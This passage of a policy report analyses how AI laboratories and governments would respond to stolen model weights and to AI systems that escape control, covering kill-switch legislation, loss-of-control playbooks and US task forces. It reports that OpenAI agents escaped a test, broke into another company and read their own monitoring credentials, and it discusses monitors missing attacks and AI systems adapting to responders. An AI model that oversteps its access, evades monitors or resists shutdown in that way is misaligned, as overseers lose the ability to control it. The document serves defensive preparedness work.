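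Staff cut access before confirming that an alert is real, because the copying may finish while they wait to be sure. If the alert turns out to be false, some researchers lose a day's work, which is a much smaller harm.

If an insider helped steal the weights, that person may be an engineer on the response team or an executive on the list of people to inform. The duty officer therefore needs the authority to suspend everyone's access, including the chief executive's, and to limit the first calls to a handful of people. One person should be able to suspend access, but restoring it should require two, so that a single insider cannot undo the response.

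Confirming the theft is likely to be slow, and the findings incomplete. Investigators would need to know whether the transfer finished, which version of the model it contained, and whether the file was encrypted. An encrypted copy is of little use without the keys, so they would also have to check whether the keys were stolen. All this requires an accurate list of where the weights are stored, which OpenAI seems to have lacked in July. By the second hour the commander will probably have to act on the assumption that the weights were stolen, and can drop that assumption later.

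No reporting deadline would require the laboratory to call the government that night. If it did call, the FBI and CISA could help only if the report reached the right people. Wasil and colleagues worry that a junior official might receive the report and not know whom to tell, or that a senior one might not see why an AI research tool is a security matter. They recommend a hotline with staff trained to recognise AI emergencies, regular drills, and written plans with contact details for AI companies, computing providers and security officials.

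The hardest disagreement would probably be over whom else to warn. Other laboratories need to know quickly because the same state may be inside their networks too. Cloud providers could look for an unfamiliar customer starting up a very large model. But investigators may want to watch the thief secretly for a few days, and any wider warning could reach the insider. The laboratory and the FBI should agree on a default before any theft, because otherwise each could reasonably wait for the other to act. A reasonable default would be to warn after 12 hours unless a named senior FBI official asks for a delay with an end date.

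Attribution can take much longer than 72 hours, but none of the laboratory's own steps in that period depends on knowing who the thief is. In the SolarWinds case, the US government took about three weeks to say publicly that Russia was probably responsible. Gekker and colleagues write that American agencies can usually identify who is behind a major cyber operation, but find it harder to produce proof that convinces the public. The agencies do name companies. eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks* (2026) reports that in September 2026 the three agencies accused six firms based in China of large-scale "distillation", which means training one model on another's answers to copy some of its abilities without access to its weights.

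The public notice can wait until the third day, though not much longer. Defenders need to know what the stolen model can do, and describing its abilities in general terms tells the thief little, since the thief already has the model. A laboratory listed on a US stock exchange may have less choice, because Securities and Exchange Commission rules adopted in 2023 require it to disclose a cyber incident within four business days of deciding that the incident is material to investors. The US attorney general can delay the disclosure on national security grounds, so someone at the laboratory needs to know how to request a delay.

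### Once the copy has left

Stolen weights keep working, whereas much of what an intruder takes in an ordinary break-in gradually loses its value once the company changes its passwords. Weights "cannot be 'unreleased'", as Wasil and colleagues put it, and a later fix to the laboratory's copy does not reach the stolen one. The thief can also try to train away the model's safeguards, which people sometimes manage to do with models whose developers publish the weights.

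Responders can still make the stolen copy less useful or punish the thief. The authority to do so is spread across many different bodies.

| Remaining option | Who holds the authority in the United States | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Limit the thief's computing power | Cloud providers, over their own customers; the Commerce Department, over chip exports | A large state may already have enough chips |
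| Prepare defenders | The laboratory, which knows the model; software makers, which write the fixes; CISA, which can give orders only to civilian federal agencies | Some fixes take years |
| Prosecute | Justice Department | The suspects may be in the country that ordered the theft |
| Impose sanctions or negotiate | The president, through the Treasury and State departments | Other countries may doubt the attribution |
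| Disrupt the thief's systems | The president, through the Defense Department | Escalation, and no assurance of reaching every copy |

Limiting a thief's computing power does least to prevent the most worrying uses. RAND cites a reported training cost of $78 million for GPT-4 and estimates that running such a model cost less than half a cent per thousand tokens (about 750 words). Someone who steals the weights avoids the training cost and pays only to run the model. Chip controls could stop a thief from serving millions of users or training a much stronger successor, but a single rack of modern AI chips could run a one-terabyte model for a small team of hackers.

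Preparing defenders is more promising, since the laboratory has already tested what the model can do. If the model is good at finding flaws in software, the laboratory could give the makers of widely used programs early access to it so that they can find and fix the flaws first. That work could start on the first day, but it has limits. In early December 2026 the NSA warned that undisclosed discoveries by AI companies threatened widely used encryption, and eight technology companies urged everybody to move to new methods as soon as possible. Nobody can replace the world's encryption in 72 hours, so defenders need to start preparing when a laboratory first discovers such abilities, whether or not anyone has stolen the model.

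The thief's advantage might not last long. *The OpenAI Hack Is Fueling a New Fight Over Open-Source AI* (Perrigo, 2026) reports that many people in the industry think the best open models are three to six months behind the leading closed ones. If they are right, anyone could download a model with the same abilities as the stolen one within about six months. That is a reason to concentrate on the first few months. Sanctions that take a year to agree would be more useful against later thefts than against this one. But a state that used those months to speed up its own AI research, as in Wasil and colleagues' scenario, might keep its lead.

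Diplomacy and punishment are the least prepared parts of the response. Gekker and colleagues write that the United States has never declared what it would do about a theft of weights, and that no office is responsible for working it out. Nobody has listed the legal powers the government could use. The experts they consulted ranked a national strategy for deterring such thefts as the top priority in AI security. The paper suggests a detailed, mostly classified internal policy and a shorter, vaguer public statement. This seems right, because a public list of exact penalties would limit the government's options, but at present a foreign state may reasonably conclude that there would be no penalty.

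### Prevention or response

Wasil and colleagues conclude that most of the government's preparation for the theft of model weights should go into preventing it. RAND's work shows how much that would involve. It defines five security levels by the attackers each should usually stop, based on interviews with 32 experts and a review of published sources.

| Level | Attackers it should usually stop | Examples of what it adds |
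|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs | Logs of who accesses sensitive systems |
| 2 | Professional hackers making a moderate or untargeted effort | Monitoring of every copy of the weights; qualified security staff always available |
| 3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders | Fewer people with access, through software that makes copying difficult |
| 4 | Most ordinary operations by leading state hackers | Limits on outgoing data built into the hardware |
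| 5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states | Storage on a completely isolated network |

In 2024, RAND considered level 5 then impossible and thought that reaching it would probably require help from national security agencies. The experts broadly agreed about the lower levels but disagreed about the higher ones. Some thought level 3 would be enough against anybody, while others thought no system could seriously hinder the most capable states.

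The leading laboratories are still a long way from the top security level. On 4 December 2026 the *Financial Times* reported that security reviews had placed OpenAI and Anthropic at or just below level 3, according to *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn* (Faisal, 2026). *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers* (Mehta, 2026) describes both companies as below level 3. Anthropic objected that RAND had made the assessments without access to its internal systems. That is a fair complaint about the exact grade, but according to Anthropic's own August risk report, its safeguards were not meant to stop sophisticated insiders or the most advanced state attacks, which are the two threats in Wasil and colleagues' scenario.

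In RAND's *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI*, Mitch, Malone and colleagues (2025) compare four ways of getting companies to improve their security, based partly on rules in industries such as nuclear power and chemicals. They expect standards that the government enforces by law to achieve the most security, including against hostile states, at the highest cost to the industry, and voluntary cooperation to achieve the least at the lowest cost. Anne Neuberger, a former US deputy national security adviser, told the *Financial Times* that the laboratories could do much more and should be required to.

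Another RAND report applies five similar levels to algorithmic insights, the ideas that make a model's training work. RAND finds these harder to protect than weights because they are spread more widely. An important idea may fit on a few pages, so a limit on outgoing data would hardly slow its theft. Investigators who find the weights untouched should still check what the intruder read.

There is a strong case for putting most of the money into prevention, because no later measure gets the weights back. That is a weaker argument against preparing a response, because RAND warned in 2024 that some measures in its higher security levels might take years to put in place. Until then, laboratories will probably have to operate with weights that a capable state could steal. RAND acknowledges that planning for the harm after a theft is important, but its report doesn't cover it. Response plans are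 also cheap, and the experts in Gekker and colleagues' study ranked incident response frameworks and playbooks third for cost-effectiveness, although only 14 people took part in the workshop that scored the priorities.

According to *Regulating AI Agents* (2026), the EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to protect them from theft, and the code of practice lists incident response among the expected protections, along with encryption and simulated attacks.

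The copying times suggest that a laboratory with money for only one improvement this year should limit how fast data can leave its network before it trains responders. Monthly practice may cut a team's response time from six hours to one, but that is still too slow if the file can leave in 13 minutes. The daily limit on outbound data gives even an unpractised team weeks to respond.

### What must happen without asking

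Only the block on large transfers has to be automatic, since 13 minutes may not be long enough to wake the duty officer. False alarms would cause little disruption. If there were one a week and staff took an hour to clear it, the laboratory would lose about 52 hours of large transfers a year, while customers continued to get answers from machines that already hold the model. Laboratories need to move weights between data centres, so two people could approve each planned transfer beforehand. An intruder might deliberately set off false alarms until tired staff turned the block off, so nobody on the night shift should be able to disable it alone.

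The duty officer should have the authority to suspend access, presume a theft, and call the FBI. Each takes minutes, and the laboratory can reverse the first two and correct the third with another phone call. The main obstacle is the embarrassment if the alarm is false. A duty officer who has locked out the chief executive and called the FBI over a faulty sensor will not want to do it again unless the laboratory has promised in writing not to punish anyone for a false alarm.

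The chief executive should keep the decisions to reopen access and to tell the public, and the government has to decide on sanctions or retaliation. Those decisions can take a day or more without giving the thief any more of the model. The decision to warn other laboratories is more urgent, because if the same thief is copying a rival's weights at 1 gigabit per second, the rival has about two hours to stop the copying. It is also the decision most likely to be assigned to the wrong level, because admitting a theft to competitors looks like a matter for the chief executive and the lawyers.

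## Proposals for a model that nobody controls

In a loss of control, an AI system may be running as many copies in several countries, and a government has nobody to bargain with. If a model is stolen, the thief still has to run it, and a government can try to find, sanction or bargain with the thief. No such loss of control is publicly known, but researchers have written plans for one, RAND has rehearsed one with former senior officials, and two members of Congress have drafted a law.

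### Three plans

The main proposals all predate the escape of OpenAI's agents in July 2026. The broadest is RAND's *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025), which defines loss of control as a failure of human oversight to constrain an autonomous, general-purpose AI, with unintended and potentially catastrophic results. It divides the problem into detection, escalation and containment, and identifies gaps in each. Experts disagree about which abilities and warning signs matter. Detection relies mainly on developers testing and monitoring their own models, which may behave differently when tested. There are also no clear thresholds for triggering an emergency response. OpenAI's on-call staff seem to have had none eleven months later, when they let their test run continue.

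Somani and colleagues want developers to write escalation protocols, rehearse them regularly and prepare containment measures that work quickly. They want governments to agree on a definition, track computing resources, consider mandatory reporting and protect employees who raise concerns. These tasks are sensible, but the main recommendations don't put anyone in charge of the response.

*The Loss of Control Playbook*, written for Apollo Research by Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), is mostly about prevention. They reviewed 130 works, extracted 12 concrete scenarios, and compared them by severity (how many people suffer, and how badly) and persistence (how hard the harm is to interrupt), using economic damage as a rough measure of both. From this they built a scale with three degrees. A "deviation" does too little damage to meet the US government's threshold for a national-level event.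 "Bounded" loss of control does great damage, but people can still contain it. "Strict" loss of control ends in human extinction. The boundary between deviation and bounded loss of control is the useful one for responders, because it roughly separates what a company can handle from what needs a government. Stix and colleagues warn that without this boundary, officials may "cry wolf" over minor failures.

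The playbook gives practical advice on where an organisation deploys an AI system, what the system can access and what it may do without asking permission. It recommends limiting the system's access and autonomy to what the task needs, which would also leave responders with less access to revoke. It calls for emergency plans that are easy to put into effect but does not contain one.

*AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, by Ross Gruetzemacher of Wichita State University, comes closest to a plan for the response itself. He adopts the *International AI Safety Report*'s definition, which covers cases where regaining control is impossible and cases where it is extremely costly. In the first kind, a response plan is no use, so governments should work beforehand to make such cases recoverable. In the second, responders go through detection, verification, response and recovery. The response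 starts with containment, which cuts the AI system off from what it needs to operate, such as data centres, networks and power. Responders then have to remove the threat before they restore those services, or the system could use them again.

The response depends on whether the loss of control is accidental or adversarial. In an accidental case, many AI agents might interact faster than people can follow and unintentionally exhaust an energy supply. Gruetzemacher recommends automatic circuit-breakers, which disconnect systems at a preset limit and reset quickly. In an adversarial case, the AI system works against the responders. They take increasingly severe steps and keep each one in place until they have verified that it is safe to lift.

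He grades the steps into three classes. Class 0 measures affect no more than about one data centre, and a developer can often take them alone. Class 1 measures shut down computing clusters, parts of networks or fleets of robots. Class 2 measures shut down power and industry over wide areas, could harm billions of people and would need the highest level of political authority.

| | Somani and colleagues | Stix and colleagues | Gruetzemacher |
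|---|---|---|---|
| What counts | Oversight fails to constrain an autonomous AI | Two degrees, one containable and one final, with "deviation" below them | Regaining control is extremely costly or impossible |
| Stages | Detection, escalation, containment | Avoid or delay becoming vulnerable, then prevent a trigger | Detection, verification, response, recovery |
| Who acts | Developers escalate and contain; governments set definitions and reporting rules | Organisations limit their systems' access; policymakers prepare plans | Automatic systems for accidents; higher authority for each costlier step against an adversary |
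| Left open | Who commands | The emergency plan | Detection, verification and cooperation between countries |

The gap in Gruetzemacher's framework matters most for Class 2. He requires extremely high confidence before anyone shuts down a power grid, but he doesn't explain how responders would reach it and concedes that they may not do so quickly. In a footnote, he suggests that protocols may be needed for defaulting to such measures if nobody can reach the people who control the infrastructure. That would be a very dangerous standing order, since an ordinary telecommunications failure could trigger it.

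### Options of last resort

*Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (Vermeer, 2025), a RAND study, covers three options the United States could carry out quickly and alone if a hostile AI had already spread around the world. It concentrates on whether they would work and does not settle who could lawfully order them, but existing law gives a rough answer.

| Option | Cost to society | Who could lawfully order it |
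|---|---|---|
| Nuclear explosions in space, to damage electronics below | Widespread loss of power and communications; a risk of nuclear war | The US president commands the weapons; a 1963 treaty bans nuclear explosions in space, though the United States has read it as not covering war |
| Shutting down the internet | Severe disruption of finance, public safety, industry and the response itself | A 1934 law gives the president wartime powers over US communications, but its reach over the internet is unsettled; no American official can command foreign networks |
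| Releasing AI programs to crowd out or delete the hostile one | Damage to other people's computers; a second system that might escape control | Courts have let the FBI remove malicious code from private computers in the United States; abroad, the president could use the military, but other states might call it an attack |

None of these proposals looks reliable. Vermeer estimates that covering an area the size of the contiguous United States with a strong electromagnetic pulse would take 50 to 100 nuclear detonations, and ordinary buildings might still shield many of the computers inside. Other nuclear powers could mistake the explosions for a first strike. The internet has so many redundant routes that a complete shutdown is probably impossible, and a partial one might hinder the responders more than the AI. Vermeer thinks the AI programs are more likely to work than the other options,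 but they are speculative, and the limits that kept them under human control might also make them too weak.

More practically, Vermeer concludes that countries and companies that plan together beforehand would have better options, including local ones such as cutting the power to one group of data centres. That requires an agreement with the operator and the electricity company, and somebody on duty at each. Gruetzemacher reaches similar conclusions, but not independently, because he reviewed Vermeer's paper before publication and builds on it.

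### An attack with no known attacker

*Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes a two-hour tabletop exercise that RAND ran four times over two months, starting in spring 2025. The participants played the senior officials who advise the president on national security. In the first half, a cyberattack on vehicles, drones, and water and power systems had killed 26 people in Los Angeles, and nobody knew who was behind it. In the second half, set a week later, the participants learned that AI agents that nobody controlled had carried out the attack, were spreading worldwide and had begun to take over factories.

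The four groups had 50 places. Current or former officials filled 17, including seven at the most senior level, and analysts filled the rest. RAND describes the participants as coming from government, universities and think tanks, and mentions no AI laboratory or cloud provider. The people who would control most of the machines were therefore missing, much as cabinet members were missing from the oil-spill exercise before Deepwater Horizon.

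The participants' decisions depended heavily on whom they blamed. If China was responsible, they wanted to deter it from using the crisis to move against Taiwan, but if a rogue AI was, they wanted China's help to lock down networks. They did not think the United States could do both, so a wrong guess in the first week could alienate a country whose help the United States needed. They identified some steps worth taking whoever was to blame, such as protecting military communications, isolating suspect data centres and preparing to disable dangerous robots. A playbook for the first hours could consist almost entirely of steps like these.

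All four groups wanted to shut down only the riskiest machines, but they did not know which machines those were or whether the government could shut them down. They fell back on the homeland security department's general list of critical sectors. All four also wanted officials to have set up a channel to China before the crisis. Two groups discussed the public's role. Some participants wanted civilians to destroy suspect machines, while others thought this would wreck equipment the response needed.

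The exercise is good evidence of what experienced officials would ask for, but it could not test whether those measures would work. In the second half, the organisers also told participants that AI agents were responsible, which real officials might struggle to establish. Smith and colleagues planned further runs in which participants would have some of the missing capabilities. Those runs should be more informative.

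### The kill-switch bill

Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced their bill on 23 July 2026, two days after OpenAI disclosed its agents' escape. "Emergencies are the wrong time to invent procedure," Lieu wrote. According to the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026), the Commerce Department had already had to "awkwardly use an export law" to shut down two Anthropic models. In August Lieu wanted Congress to pass the bill by the end of the year (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, *‘AI Kill Switch’ bill needs to be passed this year*, 2026), but it does not appear to have done so by early December.

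The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) would cover companies that earn at least $500 million a year from AI systems whose development used more than $100 million of computing. These companies would have to be able to suspend users, stop a model from running and shut it down. After a "covered incident", the homeland security secretary, acting through the head of CISA, could order any of these steps. The secretary would first consult the commerce secretary and the director of national intelligence. The company would have to preserve the model's weights and records, warn users and confirm that it had complied. A company that defied an order could face a penalty of up to $20 million a day.

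The incidents the bill covers include those in which an AI system interferes with a shutdown, hides its actions from monitors, pursues a goal its developer or operator did not intend, or does something unintended that kills at least ten people or causes $100 million in damage. But it exempts whatever happens during "red-teaming or other structured testing". CyberScoop's *The AI Kill Switch Act is repeating the Clipper Chip’s mistakes* points out that this exemption leaves out the incidents that prompted the bill. DW's *US floats AI 'kill switch' to stop rogue AI models* (2026) likewise concludes that the mechanism would not have stopped OpenAI's model. A government lawyer could reply that Hugging Face's servers were not part of OpenAI's test, but nobody should have to argue about that while the agents are still running. Like the EU's exemption for research, this one should end once an agent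 reaches a computer its developer does not own.

The bill would also do little against a model that nobody controls, because an order to a company works only while the company can still stop the model. TJ Marlin, who runs an AI security company and supports the bill in principle, told Computer Weekly (*US government to consider AI Kill Switch law*) that it could not reach open or foreign copies. Tech Policy Press (2024) similarly wrote that developers' own emergency tools have little or no effect once the weights are public. The bill would be most useful against a laboratory that could stop its model but was refusing or delaying. That power is worth having because an official facing such a laboratory may currently have to rely on a law written for another purpose.

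CyberScoop's opinion piece compares the switch with the Clipper Chip, a 1993 encryption device with built-in government access, in which researchers soon found a serious flaw. The comparison seems weak because the bill gives officials no access of their own and most laboratories can already switch off their own services. Marlin's version of the worry, that someone might steal the controls or forge the order, is more convincing. A laboratory would therefore need a way to check an order within minutes, for example by calling back a number it already holds.

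The bill does not specify how quickly the secretary must decide or who may decide in the secretary's absence. Frazier (2026), in *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?*, finds it "dangerously unclear" who would use such a kill switch, what it would shut off and when that would be justified. In Britain, the MP Alex Sobel backed an amendment in May that would have let the government turn off data centres and AI models in an emergency, but by September ministers had rejected calls for a kill switch, according to Hale (2026), in *You're still going to be steamrolled by the super intelligences*.

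### Incident command, one assumption at a time

Wildfire commanders can draw a line around a fire and find out who owns the land, but copies of a model could be on machines belonging to thousands of owners. Gruetzemacher's approach suggests organising the response by infrastructure instead, with separate teams for data centres, networks and power, since the owners of that infrastructure are easier to find than the copies. The volunteers who fought the Conficker worm did something similar by working through internet registries, but no one appears to have tried this for AI.

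The AI system may also react to the response, which makes slow, visible escalation risky. Gruetzemacher borrows his ladder of steps from nuclear strategy, where it gives the opponent a chance to back down. He uses it mainly to keep the response proportionate, but each pause between steps would also give an AI system time to adapt. He identifies a short period after an escape when a capable system still depends on machines that responders can identify. During that period, responders should probably take all the less disruptive steps simultaneously, stopping every run and revoking every credential, and save the ladder for measures that would hurt the public. Police have tried simultaneous action against human opponents, as in January 2021, when forces from eight countries worked together to seize the servers behind Emotet, a large criminal botnet.

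Responders' own tools and messages may be exposed, as OpenAI's monitoring credentials were in July. In one of RAND's four runs, participants pointed out that a rogue AI would probably have compromised ordinary telecommunications, so they would need a separate, trusted system. When an ordinary cyberattack disabled the shipping company Maersk's network in 2017, its staff improvised by using WhatsApp on their own phones. That might not be safe against an AI that could read the messages or imitate a colleague's voice. A laboratory could cheaply prepare dedicated phones, a printed list of numbers and agreed code words, but no laboratory has published evidence that it has rehearsed with them.

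Events can also move too fast for a hierarchy in which each report has to pass through several levels. The proposed remedy is to delegate authority in advance to a person or a machine. OpenAI's 30-minute rule, which makes pausing the default after a serious alert, is the clearest example of delegation to people. Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026) also describes a MuleSoft product that lets an operator stop a single agent or a whole company account and block the credentials the agent needs.

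Stock exchanges have long used automatic stops, with mixed results. American exchanges halt trading for 15 minutes if share prices fall 7%. This happened four times in March 2020, and markets reopened each time without serious trouble. China introduced a similar rule in January 2016 and dropped it within a week, because investors apparently rushed to sell before the next halt. An automatic stop for AI agents could have a similar flaw if the agents learned where the limit was.

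Finally, nobody can be sure that the emergency is over. Fire crews face a milder form of this problem, and patrol for embers after they have surrounded a fire. Gruetzemacher suggests restarting computers in a restricted "safe mode" until responders verify that the threat is gone and, in the worst case, replacing the hardware. Both are untested for this purpose. Ordinary malware can come back, as Emotet did about ten months after the police operation. OpenAI was searching only its own systems and still found another saved version of its model ten days after the alert. An incident commander would therefore need a rule for restoring services in stages while some doubt remains, and someone other than the laboratory should approve each stage.

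### False alarms and emergency powers

Many people think all this preparation is for something that will never happen. Derek Bambauer and Thinh Nguyen open their Washington Examiner piece *An ‘AI kill switch’ won’t stop doomsday. It will cause it* (2026) with a rogue AI that disables air traffic control and locks out its operators, and comment that "good science fiction makes for bad policy". The published plans contain no numbers that would refute them. Stix and colleagues decline to estimate the probability, but argue that once highly capable systems have enough access to cause a disaster, some malfunction will eventually trigger one unless safeguards keep preventing it. That may be right, but it could take three years or a hundred.

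The July attack supports both sides. AI agents broke into another company without being told to, which sceptics might have called science fiction a few years ago. But the agents ran on OpenAI's computers, and OpenAI could stop them. The AI in Vermeer's study can survive without human maintainers, a much greater ability. A reasonable planner would therefore spend most effort on smaller cases, such as a model running on a few rented machines, where inexpensive measures still work.

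Measures that do little damage also make false alarms tolerable, but if a government shuts down a region's networks by mistake, people may die. Gruetzemacher proposes that responders use a class of measures once the damage from the incident is roughly as large as the damage the measures would do. That threshold is too low when responders are unsure what caused the incident or whether the measures will work. Suppose officials are 50% sure that a rogue AI is responsible and think a shutdown has a 20% chance of stopping it. The shutdown would, on average, prevent a tenth of the harm they fear, so it would be worth ordering only if that harm were more than ten times the damage from the shutdown.

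Better detection would help, but detection has been unreliable. Anthropic tested its monitoring of Claude Opus 4.6, an earlier model, against 40 simulated attacks, running each ten times. According to Axios, the monitoring caught only eight of the attacks in all ten runs and missed half of the 40 in every run. A standing command would have to expect missed attacks and false alarms.

Gruetzemacher also recommends preparing society for the shutdowns themselves, with backup power and reserves of food and medicine. RAND's participants wanted backup systems too. These preparations would also help in a hurricane or an ordinary cyberattack, so even a sceptic about rogue AI could support them. Gruetzemacher adds that leaders would be more willing to order a shutdown if they expected the public to cope. That would help in a real emergency, but it would also make the power to order shutdowns easier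 to abuse.

The kill-switch bill has some protection against abuse, though not enough. The secretary must keep any order proportionate and report it to Congress. The company has 48 hours to ask the secretary to reconsider and 60 days to go to a federal appeals court. But the order takes effect without a judge's approval and stays in force while the secretary reconsiders, and no reply within five days counts as a refusal. The trigger is also broad. The bill's examples of loss of control include a system that alters its "operational rules" without authorisation, even if nobody is harmed, and a government that disliked a laboratory could probably find such a case.

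The bill also sets no expiration date for orders. Congress could make each order lapse after 72 hours unless a court renewed it. That would allow enough time to stop an agent and collect the evidence without putting a company out of business.

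## Who takes charge in government: the United States and China

The kill-switch bill would let the homeland security secretary order a laboratory to shut down a model. Until Congress passes it or a similar bill, American officials will depend mainly on the laboratories' cooperation, and it is unclear which official would lead. China's government already has broad emergency powers, but little public evidence shows how it would use them on an AI system.

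### From the AI Action Plan to the White House accord

The Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 included a short passage on incident response, which called for agencies to add AI to their existing response doctrine instead of writing a separate one. This was sensible, because responders cope better with a system they already know. Raunak and Cihon reminded NIST's workshop in May 2026 that the plan called for NIST to work with AI and cybersecurity companies on standards, response frameworks and equipment, including "fly-away kits" for response teams. The plan also proposed changes to CISA's playbooks for federal agencies. It did not name anyone to lead a response.

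Ten months later, NIST was still at an early stage. Raunak and Cihon asked the workshop whether existing guidance was enough, and planned to start with two lines of work, one on attacks against AI systems and the other on misuse and malfunction. Two days earlier, an OpenAI agent had left a note on the service that later became a message board for OpenAI's agents.

On 2 June President Trump signed an order that set up a cybersecurity clearinghouse and a voluntary review of the most capable models before their release, according to PPC Land. He had revoked President Biden's AI order 17 months earlier, on his first day back in office. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google welcomed the new order, Fortune (2026) reports. The review could help in an emergency, because officials who have examined a model will understand it better if it misbehaves. But a review before release is unlikely to cover an experimental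 model that a company uses only internally, like the one behind most of the Hugging Face attack.

Trump signed two more documents on 29 September, after that attack and several similar disclosures. The first, the White House's executive order *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (2026), makes "Super Intelligence" the government's preferred term for AI in official documents (Compton, 2026, *Trump signs executive order rebranding AI as 'Super Intelligence'*). The president's science adviser had 60 days, until 28 November, to draft a legal definition (Stanciuc, 2026, *Trump orders US agencies to call AI ‘super intelligence’*). The definition could matter more than the name, because Congress might later use it to decide which systems an emergency power covers.

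The second document was a voluntary accord with the leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes four layers of control that companies should establish:

- internal controls that monitor a model's abilities and alignment during training and use, and ensure that it does not hack other systems;
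- an internal team that checks whether those controls work and whether staff fix the problems they find;
- an independent outside auditor or evaluator;
- an independent committee of the board, which hears from all the others.

Banks oversee their risks in much the same way. Such a system works well for testing a control over several months. It is much less useful in an emergency on a Saturday night, because none of its four layers specifies who may stop a run. An auditor could still help by asking each company for its list of decision rights and the date of its last exercise.

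Amazon and Microsoft, which run the two largest cloud computing businesses, did not sign the accord. Google did, but the commitments cover training and deploying models, not suspending a customer's machines. If an agent escaped onto rented computers, the accord would therefore do little to help anyone reach the company that could disconnect those computers.

The accord creates no new legal requirements, though it allows that the measures might eventually become law. Trump called it "morally binding" and told reporters that AI companies should police themselves. *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026) reports that Vice President JD Vance also promoted working with the companies instead of regulating them. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that Anthropic's Dario Amodei called the accord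 only "a start", while David Sacks, a Trump AI adviser, celebrated the companies for "accepting responsibility". For emergencies, Amodei's description is closer, because nobody has accepted responsibility for running a response that involves several companies, even though each has done so for its own controls.

| Date | Step | Who has to do something | Is it binding on companies? |
|---|---|---|---|
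| July 2025 | AI Action Plan | NIST develops standards and response frameworks | No |
| May 2026 | NIST workshop | NIST collects advice and plans guidance | No |
| 2 June 2026 | Executive order | Agencies set up a clearinghouse and a review of models before release | No, the review is voluntary |
| 29 September 2026 | Executive order on terminology | Agencies change their wording; the science adviser drafts a definition | No |
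| 29 September 2026 | White House accord | Six companies set up controls and audits | No |
| October 2026 | Ten key practices | Laboratories prepare for incidents and report them | No |

### The task force and the agency left out of it

On 4 October Trump announced a task force, the Super Intelligence Force. Geller (2026) reports in *White House AI task force faces expertise, partnership challenges* that its job is to "coordinate the federal government's engagement" with AI companies, critical infrastructure operators and civil society groups. This is a much looser task than commanding a response.

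Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, leads the group. Brooks (2026), in *The Super Intelligence Force*, names three other members: Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission (FTC); Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer; and Scott Kupor, who runs the federal government's personnel office. Brooks expects the group to report to the president and to Susie Wiles, the White House chief of staff. Direct access to the president would give the group influence that most coordinating bodies lack, and a laboratory's chief executive would be unwise to ignore its calls.

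However, none of the four runs an agency that deals with cyberattacks on private companies every day. The 2016 directive on cyber incidents divides that work between the FBI, CISA and the intelligence director's office, and of their heads, only the intelligence director is on Brooks's list. According to *Justice Department creates new task force to police AI misuse* (Dille, 2026), the Justice Department, which includes the FBI, set up its own AI task force in November as its main link to Clayton's group.

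CISA has been missing from public discussions of the task force. Experts told Geller (2026), in *As the White House touts its AI task force*, that without CISA the group could struggle to work with infrastructure operators on AI security. This objection is serious because CISA has spent years building relationships with utilities and other operators, and it saves time in an emergency if the operator already knows the caller.

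CISA may lack a seat partly because it had no permanent head to send and was rebuilding after staffing cuts. The administration could also argue that CISA does not need one, because it helped write the October practices and probably still has its role of helping victims under the 2016 directive. A small group of trusted officials may also decide faster than a large committee that includes every agency.

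CISA's absence could also delay a laboratory's first call. The FTC, which Ferguson chairs, is looking into the Hugging Face incident, and the Justice Department's task force coordinates criminal and civil enforcement. A laboratory that called either would be describing its mistakes to a possible investigator or prosecutor, so its lawyers would want to review what it planned to say. CISA mainly helps victims and publishes warnings. It would make a better first contact than anyone on the task force, because a company could call it immediately with less fear that the call would become evidence.

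Leadership became more concentrated in November. After the national cyber director left, Clayton agreed to run the White House cyber office as well, while Kirsten Davies, the president's choice for the job, waits for Senate confirmation, according to *Intelligence chief Jay Clayton to lead White House cyber office* (DiMolfetta, 2026). This prevents disagreements between the heads of the AI task force, the cyber office and the intelligence community, since Clayton holds all three jobs. But a serious AI emergency would need most of his attention for days. During the Deepwater Horizon spill, Thad Allen gave up running the Coast Guard after five weeks and stayed on as National Incident Commander. The White House should name a deputy who can take over Clayton's AI role completely in an emergency, and tell the laboratories who it is.

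Cilluffo and Sellers (2026), who work on infrastructure security at Auburn University, made the critics' broader case in *The president has called for AI leadership. Here's the mission*, before Trump announced the task force's members. They argue that warnings achieve little "unless someone has the authority, resources and responsibility to act". They don't much mind whether an AI czar, a new force or an existing agency takes that role. They want officials to be able to make a company limit or suspend a dangerous activity until independent reviewers have seen evidence that it is safe. They also want companies to preserve evidence of serious incidents and report them quickly to the government and the organisations affected.

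After Anthropic's October disclosure, the task force told companies to report incidents immediately, which is a step towards the second demand. It can do less about the first demand, because an intelligence director has no general power to give orders to private companies and does not gain that power by being appointed AI czar.

In late November the White House described a coordinated effort to modernise federal systems and protect infrastructure (*President Trump Unleashes Whole-of-Government Effort to Protect America’s Critical Infrastructure*). Better-protected systems would make an escaped agent's work harder. But involving the whole government makes it more important to settle which part a laboratory should call.

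### The ten practices

The October guidance from NIST, NSA and CISA is the most useful thing the US government has produced on AI incidents. It applies to organisations that train or test highly capable agents on long tasks with little supervision, as OpenAI was doing in July. Its ten practices fall into five stages, and each stage addresses something that went wrong in 2026.

| Stage | Practices | An example from 2026 |
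|---|---|---|
| Prepare | Technical controls; readiness of staff and organisation | OpenAI's agents could exchange messages through a shared service |
| Detect | Monitoring; testing and securing the monitors | OpenAI did not monitor the agents' reasoning, and they later read its monitoring tool's credentials |
| Respond | Evidence; mitigation and shutdown | OpenAI let the test run continue on 27 June |
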